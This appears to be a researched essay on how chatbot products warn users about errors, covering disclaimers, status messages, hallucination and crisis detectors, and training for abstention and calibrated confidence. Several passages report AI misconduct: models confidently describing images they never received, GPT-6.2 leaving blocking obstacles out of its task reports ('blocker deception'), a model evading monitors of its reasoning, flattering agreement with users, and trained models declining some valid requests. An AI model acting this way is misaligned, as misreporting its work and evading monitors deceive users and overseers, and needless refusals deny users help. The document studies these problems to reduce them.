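The notice tested here differed from ChatGPT's footer in three ways, any of which might have helped, so this was not a trial of that footer. Its text was fixed, but it came at the end of the answer, where anyone who read that far would see it. It used the word "I", so it read like an admission by the chatbot, and it told people to adapt the answer to their own problem. Position alone may not matter much. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) surveyed 52 people and found that a disclaimer's placement had no significant effect on how much they felt it influenced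 them, although so small a survey could easily miss an effect.

The procedure may have helped too. Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, so they had already thought about the problem. Many people ask a chatbot first and have no answer of their own to compare with the chatbot's.

Some of the same researchers ran an earlier experiment in a real course. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (2024), Bo, Kumar and colleagues gave 199 computer science students in Canada access to a GPT-4 tutor for an assignment that earned bonus marks. For the first question, the students answered alone and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help. For some students, the researchers instructed the tutor in its system prompt to end each response with a disclaimer about its limitations. Because the tutor generated the disclaimer, the wording could vary between responses.

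The tutor was often wrong or unhelpful on this question, and students lost an average of 0.1 marks out of 1 by revising their answers, even though their confidence rose. Students whose tutor gave disclaimers lost 0.05 marks, and the others lost 0.14. Bo, Kumar and colleagues concluded that disclaimers improved performance, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). The students with disclaimers wrote significantly longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words instead of 22, perhaps because they explained their questions more carefully.

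This experiment also couldn't detect underreliance well, because when most of the advice is poor, a warning that makes people ignore all of it will raise their scores. Its students were skeptical from the start, rating their trust in chatbots' answers at 3.15 out of 7, so the disclaimer may have helped people who already had doubts. That makes it harder to attribute the medical students' result entirely to their low trust.

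None of the students mentioned the disclaimer in their comments. They asked for features such as references to the course material and a percentage showing the tutor's confidence in each answer. Some wanted the course staff to guarantee that the tutor was reliable. One wanted any mistakes in an exam answer to count against the tutor and not the student. The students wanted to check less, or to check more easily, but a disclaimer gives them more checking to do.

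Results are less consistent for medical advice. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people fifteen exchanges with a chatbot about problems such as chest pain, a rash and a child's fever. Disclaimers such as advice to consult a healthcare provider made people more willing to seek a second opinion in some cases but not in others. The comparison is rough because the disclaimers differed in wording and strength, and the exchanges differed in other ways. The study also recorded only what participants said they would do.

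The accuracy of the advice mattered much more. On average, people trusted inaccurate advice about two points less on a seven-point scale, whatever the chatbot's tone. They still missed some errors. For example, 36% agreed that an inaccurate answer about a headache with disturbed vision was accurate. The disclaimers would have been most useful for errors like this one, which many people couldn't spot themselves.

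### General and specific warnings

A firmer instruction than the footer does not reliably help either. *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) reports four experiments in which researchers told some participants to remain skeptical and check each piece of advice from an AI that sometimes misclassified things, while others received only information. The instruction helped in only one experiment. Overall, participants told to be skeptical were no more accurate in their judgments than the others, and if anything slightly less accurate.

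In the study by Spearing and colleagues mentioned earlier, a message discrediting AI lowered people's trust in it but did not significantly reduce the influence of false claims. In the first experiment, the message was a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems absorb human biases and invent facts. Spearing and colleagues suggest that its readers may not have known enough about economics to see what was wrong with the article. People who suspect an error but can't find it have to accept or reject the whole article.

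The researchers therefore added a correction in a second experiment, with 620 new participants. This time the article contained fabricated evidence, including an invented professor whose research supposedly showed that tax incentives had raised innovation and patent filings by 30%. After reading the article, some participants saw a correction of only 77 words. It said that fact-checkers had found some of its arguments misleading and summarized the main criticisms of trickle-down economics, but it didn't address each false claim.

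The correction significantly reduced the article's influence, although people who read the correction still agreed with the article's position more than people who had never seen the misleading arguments. When people read a general warning about AI before the article and the correction after it, the article had no detectable influence. General warnings may therefore be useful when combined with something more specific.

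However, the specific correction was not clearly better than the general warning alone, and the difference between them was well within the range of chance. The general warning, which the researchers had lengthened to 301 words for this experiment, also seemed to reduce the article's influence, but the reduction was not statistically significant.

A correction of this kind also requires somebody to know that the text is wrong. A chatbot company usually doesn't know when an answer is wrong, and if it did, it could simply replace the answer. But it may know what sort of question its chatbot tends to get wrong. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) used this kind of knowledge to write warnings that described a system's weak points. These descriptions helped people catch the system's errors and, according to Blanchard and colleagues, also improved appropriate reliance.

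An airline, for example, might find that its chatbot handles baggage questions well but often misstates the refund rules for flights operated by a partner. A notice about partner refunds would give customers a reason to check those answers and trust the rest. The airline might also say in the notice where to check. A general-purpose chatbot has too many weak areas to list, so its developer would have to choose a few to warn about or show each warning only when it was relevant.

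None of the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed compared different kinds of content within the same experiment. A study that used only medical questions, for instance, couldn't show whether people check medical answers more carefully than other answers. It is plausible that users already know to be careful with a dose or a legal deadline, but these studies haven't tested that.

### Minutes in an experiment, years of use

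Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies of how people respond to AI advice. All examined reliance, but by their count only six examined verification and two examined skepticism. When a warning doesn't change people's decisions, researchers therefore often can't tell at which step it failed. A larger footer might help people who hadn't noticed the warning, but it wouldn't help people who checked the answer and missed the error.

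The trials were also short. Spearing and colleagues' experiments took about ten minutes, and people saw ChatGPT's notice once. Participants in the LSAT experiment saw their disclaimer four times. A regular chatbot user may see the same footer thousands of times, and habituation would probably weaken any initial effect. Bo and colleagues expect disclaimers to work best for new users and for products used only occasionally. Experience could also strengthen a notice's effect if a user who has been misled by an invented fact takes the warning more seriously, but a ten-minute experiment can't measure either effect of experience.

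In ordinary use, the notice also competes with the company's advertising. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the organization warning people about its chatbot is usually promoting it too, and that presenting a product as reliable encourages people to skip the checking the notice is meant to prompt. The trials did not reproduce this conflict, since participants saw a warning or no warning without first seeing weeks of marketing.

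Studies of organizations' chatbots in real use remain rare, according to Blanchard and colleagues. A company could run one by hiding the footer from a random group of users for several months, much as Google compared versions of its browser warning. Measuring the result would be harder than it was for Google, which could count how many people turned back from a website. A chatbot company can record whether users open a cited source, question an answer or ask again, and Blanchard and colleagues recommend using this kind of data. But it can't see a user looking something up in a book or asking a doctor, and unless it knows which answers were wrong, it can't tell whether those were the ones users checked more.

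## When can software tell that a warning is needed?

A warning that appears only when there is a problem might hold users' attention longer than a footer, but the product first has to detect the problem. Sometimes the software around the model has a record of it, as when an upload fails. At other times it can only estimate from the text of a message or answer whether a user is in danger or a claim is false, so some of its warnings will be mistaken.

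### Problems the software has on record

A chatbot product includes ordinary software that passes messages to the model and carries out the model's tool calls. This software records whether an image arrived with a message, whether a file opened, whether a web search returned an error, and whether the user has turned memory off. The model's answer may not reflect any of this.

In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave the leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images without the images. The questions came from 20 categories, many of them medical or scientific. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time, a behavior the researchers call a mirage. When the researchers added instructions common in tests of image understanding, most of the models did this 90% to 100%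 of the time.

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image that they had not attached, 200 times for each kind. The model often answered "normal" or declined to diagnose, but it named a disease more often. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Someone whose photo of a mole fails to upload could get a diagnosis of skin cancer, with nothing in the answer to suggest that the model never received the photo.

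OpenAI had already tried to train this behavior out of its models. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some requests lacked an important input, such as an image. In others, OpenAI disabled the model's tools or made them return error codes. OpenAI then compared the new model with its predecessor, o3, and counted the responses that misrepresented what the model had done or seen.

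| Test | o3 | GPT-5 with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about charts, with the images removed | 87% | 9% |
| Web research with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle the model can't overcome | 47% | 17% |

Both models are old now, but the table shows that training can change this behavior a great deal. The behavior still remained in about one case in ten. OpenAI gave the first figure more exactly as 86.7% when it launched GPT-5. GPT-5 was among the models that did badly in Asadi and colleagues' test a few months later, so its good result on charts may not have carried over to other kinds of picture. The two tests also judged answers differently and may not have used the same version of GPT-5.

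When an image fails to upload, the software can display "Your image did not upload" every time, so the company doesn't need to rely on the chatbot's training. The software can also hold the user's message until they try again or choose to continue without the picture. Safety engineers would call this hold a guard because it protects people who ignore the notice.

An image that the user forgot to attach is harder to handle. The software can detect with certainty that no image arrived, but that is true of most messages, and a notice on every one would be another footer. The product has to infer that the words "this X-ray" refer to something missing. The model is well placed to make that inference, and the software could help by adding a line to the model's input stating that no image is attached. Asadi and colleagues found a hint that this would work. When they told models that there was no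 image and asked them to guess, the models scored markedly lower than when the prompt let them assume that there was one. The researchers think that an open request to guess makes models more cautious, though they didn't test it as a remedy.

A user can also attach the wrong image, such as another patient's scan. A status message can't help here, because the software has recorded only that a file arrived. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a training method that reduced mirages in ten models. The models answered questions about unusable images as if the images were valid 45% to 88% of the time before training, and 3% to 18% of the time afterward. The method eliminated the problem for blank images. The remaining mistakes involved real images that were the right type but not the ones the questions were about. The trained models also declined to answer some questions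 about valid images.

A status message may mislead users even when the right image is attached. Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept, on average, 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on six tests of image understanding when they got no images. The models could often work out the answer from the question. If a model does this with an image attached, the message "1 image attached" is true, but a user could easily take it to mean that the answer was based on the image. Asadi and colleagues suggest checking whether a model's answers to some type of question change when the image is removed. If they hardly change, the model isn't basing them on the image. A company could run this check on a sample of questions before release to learn where its product needs a warning.

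### Obstacles missing from the model's report

Status messages become more useful as chatbots take on longer tasks. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands and then report on them in a few sentences, which may be all the user reads. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* disclosed that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception".

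On most other tests of this kind, the new models did about as well as the previous one, GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argued that as models improve, such tests become more misleading and the challenge grows, so similar scores mean that developers are losing ground.

OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, without retraining the model. Getting a model to report a missing file this way is probably easier than getting it to recognize a false belief, because the error message is already in the text the model is working from. But the instructions are part of Codex, so a developer who builds another product on the same model has to write and test similar ones.

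The software that runs an agent's commands could also report failures itself. It might print "sales_march.csv: not found" and "Tests: not run" under the model's summary. These lines would appear even if the model left the problems out.

Agents run into errors constantly and get around most of them. An agent may look for a file in two wrong folders before finding it in the third. A list of forty such failures would bury the one that mattered, much as unnecessary drug alerts bury the important ones. The log also doesn't show which failure left the job unfinished, and some obstacles produce no error at all. For example, if the March file contains February's figures, every command will still succeed.

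A company would therefore do better to choose a few events that nearly always matter. Its software could report that the tests never ran, that the agent never opened a file the user named, or that an email didn't go out. The model still has to explain the consequences. "I couldn't find the March file, so the total covers only January and February" is far more useful than "not found", as long as the model writes it.

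A detector could also read the model's reasoning, the text it produces before its final answer, and look for obstacles that the report omits. This can work only while the reasoning reveals them. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. A record of commands doesn't have this weakness because the software writes it as the commands run.

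### Recognizing a risky request

Most errors produce no log entry. In 2023 a lawyer, Schwartz, gave a New York court a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Schwartz had assumed that ChatGPT was drawing on a source lawyers couldn't otherwise reach, and told the judge, "I did not comprehend that ChatGPT could fabricate cases" (Fortune, 2023).

ChatGPT's homepage at the time carried the warning "May occasionally generate incorrect information." In The Verge's *OpenAI isn’t doing enough to make ChatGPT’s limitations clear*, James Vincent accepted that users deserve some blame for ignoring such warnings but argued that OpenAI should do more. He suggested, among other things, that ChatGPT detect requests for citations and add a caution when they occur. Willison agreed that the existing warning had failed and called for tips inside the conversation.

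A caution such as "ChatGPT can invent court cases. Look up each one in a legal database" would have addressed Schwartz's exact misunderstanding when it mattered. He might still have ignored it, since he also admitted that he failed "miserably" at checking the citations.

The Verge's proposal calls for an input detector, which examines the user's message before the model answers. It only has to recognize types of requests that often lead to errors. The simplest version is a list of words such as "cite" and "case law", but this would miss "What have courts said about this?" and trigger a needless warning for "How do I cite a podcast?" A classifier, which is a model trained on labeled examples, handles varied wording better. It gives each message a score, and the warning appears when the score exceeds a threshold set by the company. A lower threshold catches more risky requests but also causes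 more false alarms.

Input detectors go out of date. A warning on every request for citations made sense in 2023, when ChatGPT often produced them from memory. If a later version looks up nearly every case in a database, most of the warnings will appear above correct citations, and users will learn to ignore them. An input detector also can't anticipate everything in the answer. If a user asks whether an airline must pay for an injury, the answer may contain citations the user didn't request.

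An output detector examines the answer instead. Whatever the question was, it could pick out every case name in the answer and look each one up in a database. The product would again be relying on something close to a recorded fact, since a case is either in the database or it isn't. This lookup would have caught Schwartz's invented cases, but it wouldn't catch a real case that says the opposite of what the chatbot claims. To catch that, someone or something has to read and understand the case.

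Software can also check facts more generally. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 on open-ended factual questions, it used another model, o3, to list every factual claim in an answer. o3 then checked the claims in batches of ten, searching the web and marking each one true, false or unsure. To validate a similar checker on everyday ChatGPT requests, OpenAI had people judge some of the same claims, and they agreed with the checker 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the checker tended to catch real errors that the people had missed.

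OpenAI built these checkers to measure error rates across many answers, where a checker's occasional mistakes matter less. Using one for live warnings would make each answer slower and more expensive. The disagreements also show that it can be unclear whether a claim is wrong. A false alarm could send a user to check something that a careful reader would have accepted.

### Asking the model the same question ten times

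Some output detectors don't need an outside source. They check whether a model's answer changes when it is asked the same question again, as made-up answers often do. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, Nature, 2024) presents the best-known method of this kind.

Suppose a user asks what year a small museum opened. The software has the model answer ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. It then groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. For example, "1952" and "It opened in 1952" go in the same group. Another language model can do this sorting. The software then calculates the semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, the semantic entropy is the sum of −*p* × log₂ *p* over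 all the groups.

| Ten answers | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All say 1952 | 1 × 0 | 0 |
| Five say 1952, three say 1958, two say 1961 | (0.5 × 1) + (0.3 × 1.74) + (0.2 × 2.32) | 1.49 |
| Ten different years | 10 × (0.1 × 3.32) | 3.32 |

If a company showed a warning whenever the result was above 1, the user would see one for the second and third rows but not for the first. Grouping by meaning is important because if the software compared only the wording, ten different sentences that all gave the year as 1952 would score 3.32, the same as ten different years.

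Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. On average, it had a 79% chance of rating a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one, compared with 69% for a version that ignored meaning and 50% for chance. The ratings are useful, but a product that relied on them alone would put warnings on many correct answers and miss many wrong ones.

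The method finds arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, but misses consistent ones. If a model has learned a popular myth from its training data, it may repeat the myth ten times, and the semantic entropy will be zero. A flattering model may likewise praise a bad business plan on every attempt. Users can't discover these consistent errors by asking the question again, either.

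Disagreement isn't always a sign of error, either. Ten requests for a good detective novel should produce several titles. Generating ten answers also takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one. Kossen and colleagues reduced this computation in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) by training a small detector to estimate the semantic entropy from the model's internal activity during a single answer. A chatbot company could also use the full method only for certain questions, such as those about doses and dates.

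### Detectors for people in crisis

Chatbot companies already use detectors to find people who may be thinking about suicide. *Protecting the well-being of our users* (Anthropic, December 2025) describes one such system. A small AI model scans conversations on Claude.ai, and when it finds signs of suicidal thoughts, a banner lets the user chat with a trained professional, call a helpline or look up services in their country. The listings come from ThroughLine, which keeps a verified directory of helplines in more than 170 countries.

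The banner appears alongside the model's own reply, which Anthropic also shapes through training. In Anthropic's tests on single messages that involved clear risk, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6% of the time. The banner gives the user a correct telephone number even when the model responds poorly, and it doesn't depend on how the model behaves late in a long conversation.

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) estimates how common such messages are. In a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people, based on the 800 million weekly users OpenAI reported that month. About 0.05% of all messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI cautioned that because these events are so rare, small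 changes in how they are measured can change the numbers considerably.

The same post says that OpenAI had expanded access to crisis hotlines in ChatGPT and had begun sending sensitive conversations to safer models. *Introducing parental controls* (September 2025) describes a stronger response for teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's. When OpenAI's systems detect possible self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the conversation, and OpenAI alerts the parents if there are signs of acute distress.

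### Why most crisis alarms would be false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose that 0.05% of messages signal a crisis, as OpenAI estimated, and that a detector catches 95% of them (its sensitivity) and stays silent on 99% of the others (its specificity). The sensitivity and specificity are illustrative and don't describe either company's system. A million messages would produce these results:

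| | Signals a crisis | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 475 | 9,995 | 10,470 |
| No alarm | 25 | 989,505 | 989,530 |
| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 475 of the 10,470 alarms are right, or about 4.5%. There are 21 false alarms for every true one, although the detector is wrong about just 1% of the ordinary messages. Making it sensitive enough to catch all 500 crisis messages would raise the share of correct alarms only to 4.8%. Raising its specificity to 99.9% instead would cut the false alarms to about 1,000, and 32% of the alarms would then be right.

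Whether 4.5% is good enough depends on what the software does after an alarm. A banner shown by mistake takes most people a second or two to get past, while a missed message could lead to a death. Showing the banner to 21 people who don't need it in order to reach one who does seems reasonable. Sending the conversation to a more careful model inconveniences the user even less, if that model is about as helpful.

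However, some users will see more false alarms than others. A novelist writing about a character's death, a nurse, or someone grieving for a relative could see the banner every day. They may stop noticing it, as people do with other false alarms, and some of them may one day need it. Others may find it insulting. Anthropic designed its detector to respond to fiction about suicide, presumably because people sometimes describe their own thoughts as a character's. By that standard, the novelist's banner isn't a false alarm. A company has to decide what the banner is for before it can measure how often the detector is wrong.

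Alerts to parents are different because, if 95% of them were mistaken, they would frighten families, expose private conversations and perhaps teach teenagers to hide their distress. That is a strong reason for OpenAI to have people review the conversations first. OpenAI acknowledges that some alerts will still be mistaken, but prefers this to staying silent.

ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. At that volume, the detector in the example would raise about 26 million alarms a day, too many for people to review. A second detector could check the messages that set off the first. If it were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's, 82% of the remaining alarms would be right. In practice their mistakes would overlap, since a realistic suicide scene could mislead both. The rest of the conversation would provide better evidence, because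 it often makes clear whether the user is writing a novel.

Factual errors are much more common than crises, so an error detector can be far less accurate than a crisis detector and still have a larger share of correct alarms. Its main problem is that users may take the absence of a warning to mean the answer is correct.

### What an unmarked answer implies

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect*. Facebook had been labeling some false stories as disputed by fact-checkers, but they can't examine every story. The researchers suspected that readers would assume unlabeled stories had passed a check.

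In one experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. When no headlines were labeled, people would consider sharing 29.8% of the false ones. When some of the false headlines carried a warning, people would consider sharing 16.1% of those and 36.2% of the false headlines without a warning. A larger experiment, with 5,271 people, found the same kind of effect on whether people believed the headlines.

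A chatbot that marks doubtful answers could have the same effect. Suppose that 10 of 100 answers are wrong, and that a detector marks 6 of these along with 9 of the 90 correct ones. Of the 15 marked answers, 40% are wrong, so the mark is worth heeding. Of the 85 unmarked answers, 4 are wrong, or just under 5%. Users therefore have reason to trust an unmarked answer somewhat more than they would without a detector, but it would be a mistake to treat it as checked.

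The four remaining errors are also unlikely to be a random selection. With semantic entropy, they would mostly be consistent errors, such as popular myths, which the detector gets no better at catching by sampling more answers. The absence of a mark is not evidence that an answer is free of such errors, but it makes them look safer. Status messages carry a milder version of this risk, because a user who sees one missing file listed may assume that everything else went well.

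Pennycook and colleagues found a way to prevent the effect. For a third group, they also labeled some of the true headlines as verified. People in this group were willing to share 26.9% of the false headlines that had no label, slightly fewer than people who saw no labels at all. Because some headlines were now marked as verified, those without a label looked unchecked.

Google tried something similar in 2023 with Bard, the chatbot that became Gemini. Users could press a button to compare an answer with search results. Statements turned green if the search found similar content on the web, and orange if it found nothing or seemed to find content that contradicted them. The rest stayed plain. This design makes it clearer that a plain sentence hasn't been checked, but users have to remember to press the button. Similar content on the web also doesn't prove that a statement is true, so a popular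 myth could turn green, which would be worse than leaving it unmarked.

### Rewriting the message instead of warning

Flattery is especially hard to detect because agreeing with a user is often correct, so a detector has to determine whether the user was wrong. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, found a remedy that depends only on whether the user has asked a question or made a statement.

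For *Ask don't tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues wrote yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medical topics. They turned each question into ten statements that differed in how certain the user sounded, whether the statement was in the first or third person, and whether it affirmed or denied the claim. For example, "Is my friend avoiding me?" could become "I am convinced that my friend is avoiding me." They gave all the versions to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two other models graded the replies for sycophancy.

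The models showed almost no agreement with the user when the input was a question, and 24 percentage points more when the same content was a statement. Among statements, they agreed most when the user claimed to be convinced, less when the user claimed to believe something, and least when the user stated it plainly. They also agreed more with "I believe" than with "the user believes". Dubois and colleagues think models detect how committed a user is to a position and adjust their agreement to match.

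The researchers then had models turn the statements into questions. In one version, they told a single model to rephrase the user's message as a question before answering. In the other, one model rephrased the message and a second model answered the resulting question. Both versions reduced sycophancy much more than an instruction not to be sycophantic, and the two-model version reduced it most.

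The weak result for the direct instruction fits OpenAI's experience. After withdrawing a flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, OpenAI wrote that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's answers less than further training does. An instruction to rephrase is also a line in a system prompt, but it gives the model a definite step to carry out. "Don't be sycophantic" still leaves the model with the hard task of working out which of its agreements are excessive.

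Unlike a warning, rewriting requires nothing of the user. It also does little harm when it isn't needed, because the model can still answer yes if the user's belief was correct.

The evidence comes from single messages the researchers wrote, on matters with no clear factual answer, and the scores depended heavily on which model did the grading. UK AISI says the method still needs testing in longer conversations and with messages from real people. It also points out that some messages call for support. Someone who writes "I can't cope since my mother died" isn't asking for a balanced assessment. In the two-model version, the second model might receive only a neutral question about grief, without the words that showed how the user felt. A product using this method would have to run its crisis detector on the original message first.

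## Can a model be trained to recognize and state its own limits?

Developers can train a model to decline to answer or to state how confident it is. Both kinds of training work, but they work better on questions like those used in training than on other kinds of questions. The usual methods of training and grading models also work against them by rewarding guessing.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, think such guesses come partly from how models first learn and partly from how developers later grade them.

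In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Spelling follows patterns that the model can learn from many examples, but birthdays don't. If the training text never gives a person's birthday, the model still learns what a sentence about a birthday looks like and completes it with a plausible date.

Kalai and colleagues proved a lower limit on these errors by comparing writing true statements with judging whether statements are true. Any language model can serve as a judge if it accepts every statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability. If half the statements it judges are true and half are random falsehoods, its rate of false statements when it writes is at least about twice its rate of mistakes when it judges, apart from two corrections that are usually small. No judge can do well on birthdays it has never seen, so the model will get many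 of them wrong when it writes.

The limit depends on how often facts appear in the training text. If 20% of birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should give a wrong date for at least about 20% of birthdays. The share of facts that appear only once is a good estimate of how much the text leaves out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. Removing every error from the training text would not change this result, nor would adding many examples of people admitting they don't know something.

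The proof applies to a model straight after pretraining, and it doesn't show that false answers are inevitable, since a model that always replied "I don't know" would never give one. Later training can teach a model to admit that it doesn't know instead of guessing, and it has already made guesses much less common. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers score the results has kept this training from going further.

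Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth zero. Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined worked this way. The tenth gave some credit for admitting uncertainty, but possibly less than for an otherwise fair answer that contained invented facts.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered nearly all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but o4-mini still scored slightly higher on accuracy. A company that chose between them on accuracy would pick the model that gave users more wrong answers.

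### Making wrong answers cost something

Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers. The test sets a confidence threshold, *t*, and gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. If a model has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points on average. This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model gains by answering only when its confidence exceeds the threshold.

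With a threshold of 75%, for example, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. At 60% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − (0.4 × 3) = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. At 80% confidence, it is 0.8 − (0.2 × 3) = +0.2 points, so the model should answer. The table shows the results for the same two confidence levels at other thresholds.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Value of answering when 60% sure | Value of answering when 80% sure |
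|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Older versions of the SAT, an American university admission test, also took points off for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state the penalty. How confident a model should be before it answers depends on the stakes, because inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing the number of people an elevator can carry. No single level of caution scores best under every penalty, but a model that is given the penalty can do well under all of them by adjusting its caution to match.

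In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tried this on four leading models from late 2025, using the SimpleQA questions. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that the two answers disagreed. Accuracy in the table is the share of all questions answered correctly. The penalized score gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the question stated an equivalent scoring rule.

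| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the check | Penalized score | Penalized score with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced wrong answers in all four models, but it also lowered their accuracy because some of the answers it withheld were right. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the check, even though it improved every model's penalized score.

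Stating the rule also helped without the check. GPT-5's penalized score was 0.05 when the question didn't mention a penalty and 0.18 when it did. A chatbot company could get a similar benefit by injecting an instruction about how serious an error would be. But when the penalty was 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by answering nothing. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. An instruction can make a model more cautious, but it can't correct the model's inflated estimate of its chance of being right.

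Changing the tests won't affect users unless developers train their models to do well on the new versions. *TruthRL*, by Wei and colleagues (2026), applies such a score directly in training, with a reward that treats admitting ignorance differently from answering wrongly. Real questions also rarely come with a stated penalty. Someone who asks about a drug dose won't add that a mistake loses nine points, so the model has to estimate how serious a mistake would be.

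### Training a model to state its confidence

A model that abstains withholds answers that may be right. If its confidence in a date is 70%, it could instead give the date with that figure and let the user decide whether to check. This is useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to state its confidence along with its answer. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns to produce those that earn a higher reward. Developers usually give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing just as ordinary tests do. Damani and colleagues subtracted from this reward the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the 1 or 0 its answer had earned.

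A right answer given with 90% confidence then earns 1 − (0.9 − 1)² = 0.99, while a wrong answer given with the same confidence earns 0 − (0.9 − 0)² = −0.81. Compared with ordinary training, high confidence barely changes the reward for a right answer but greatly lowers the reward for a wrong one.

Under this rule, a model scores highest on average when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model gets 60% of a certain type of question right. If it always states 90% confidence, it scores 0.99 for each right answer and −0.81 for each wrong one, which averages 0.27. If it states 60%, it scores 0.84 for each right answer and −0.36 for each wrong one, which averages 0.36.

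The point for correctness matters because, with only the squared gap, a model could give an absurd answer, report 0% confidence and receive no penalty. With the extra point, a model that reports its true chance of being right, *p*, earns *p*² on average. It therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that answer's true chance of being right.

Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that required facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets, including trivia, mathematics and graduate-level science.

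To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its answers that were right. An error of 0.37 means that confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 37 percentage points. They also trained a second model, a detector, to read the first model's answers and estimate the chance that each was right.

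| Version | Accuracy, familiar | Calibration error, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | Calibration error, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, with a separate detector | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On familiar questions, the new reward almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one point. With the ordinary reward, the model got 63% of these questions right, and its confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its calibration error was 37 points, about what it would have been if the model had always claimed to be certain.

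On unfamiliar questions, the ordinary reward made calibration worse than it had been before reinforcement learning. The new reward roughly halved the error to 21 points, which is still large. If such a model reported 90% confidence, its accuracy could easily be about 70%. When the researchers had the model answer the same question several times, it sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

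The separate detector did nearly as well as the retrained model, but the retrained model was better at ranking answers to unfamiliar questions. It had a 68% chance of giving a right answer more confidence than a wrong one, compared with 58% for the detector. In a second experiment with mathematics training, the detector was better on familiar problems (78% to 67%), and the retrained model was slightly better on unfamiliar ones. A company that knows what its users will ask could therefore get much of the benefit from a detector, although running a second large model makes every answer more expensive.

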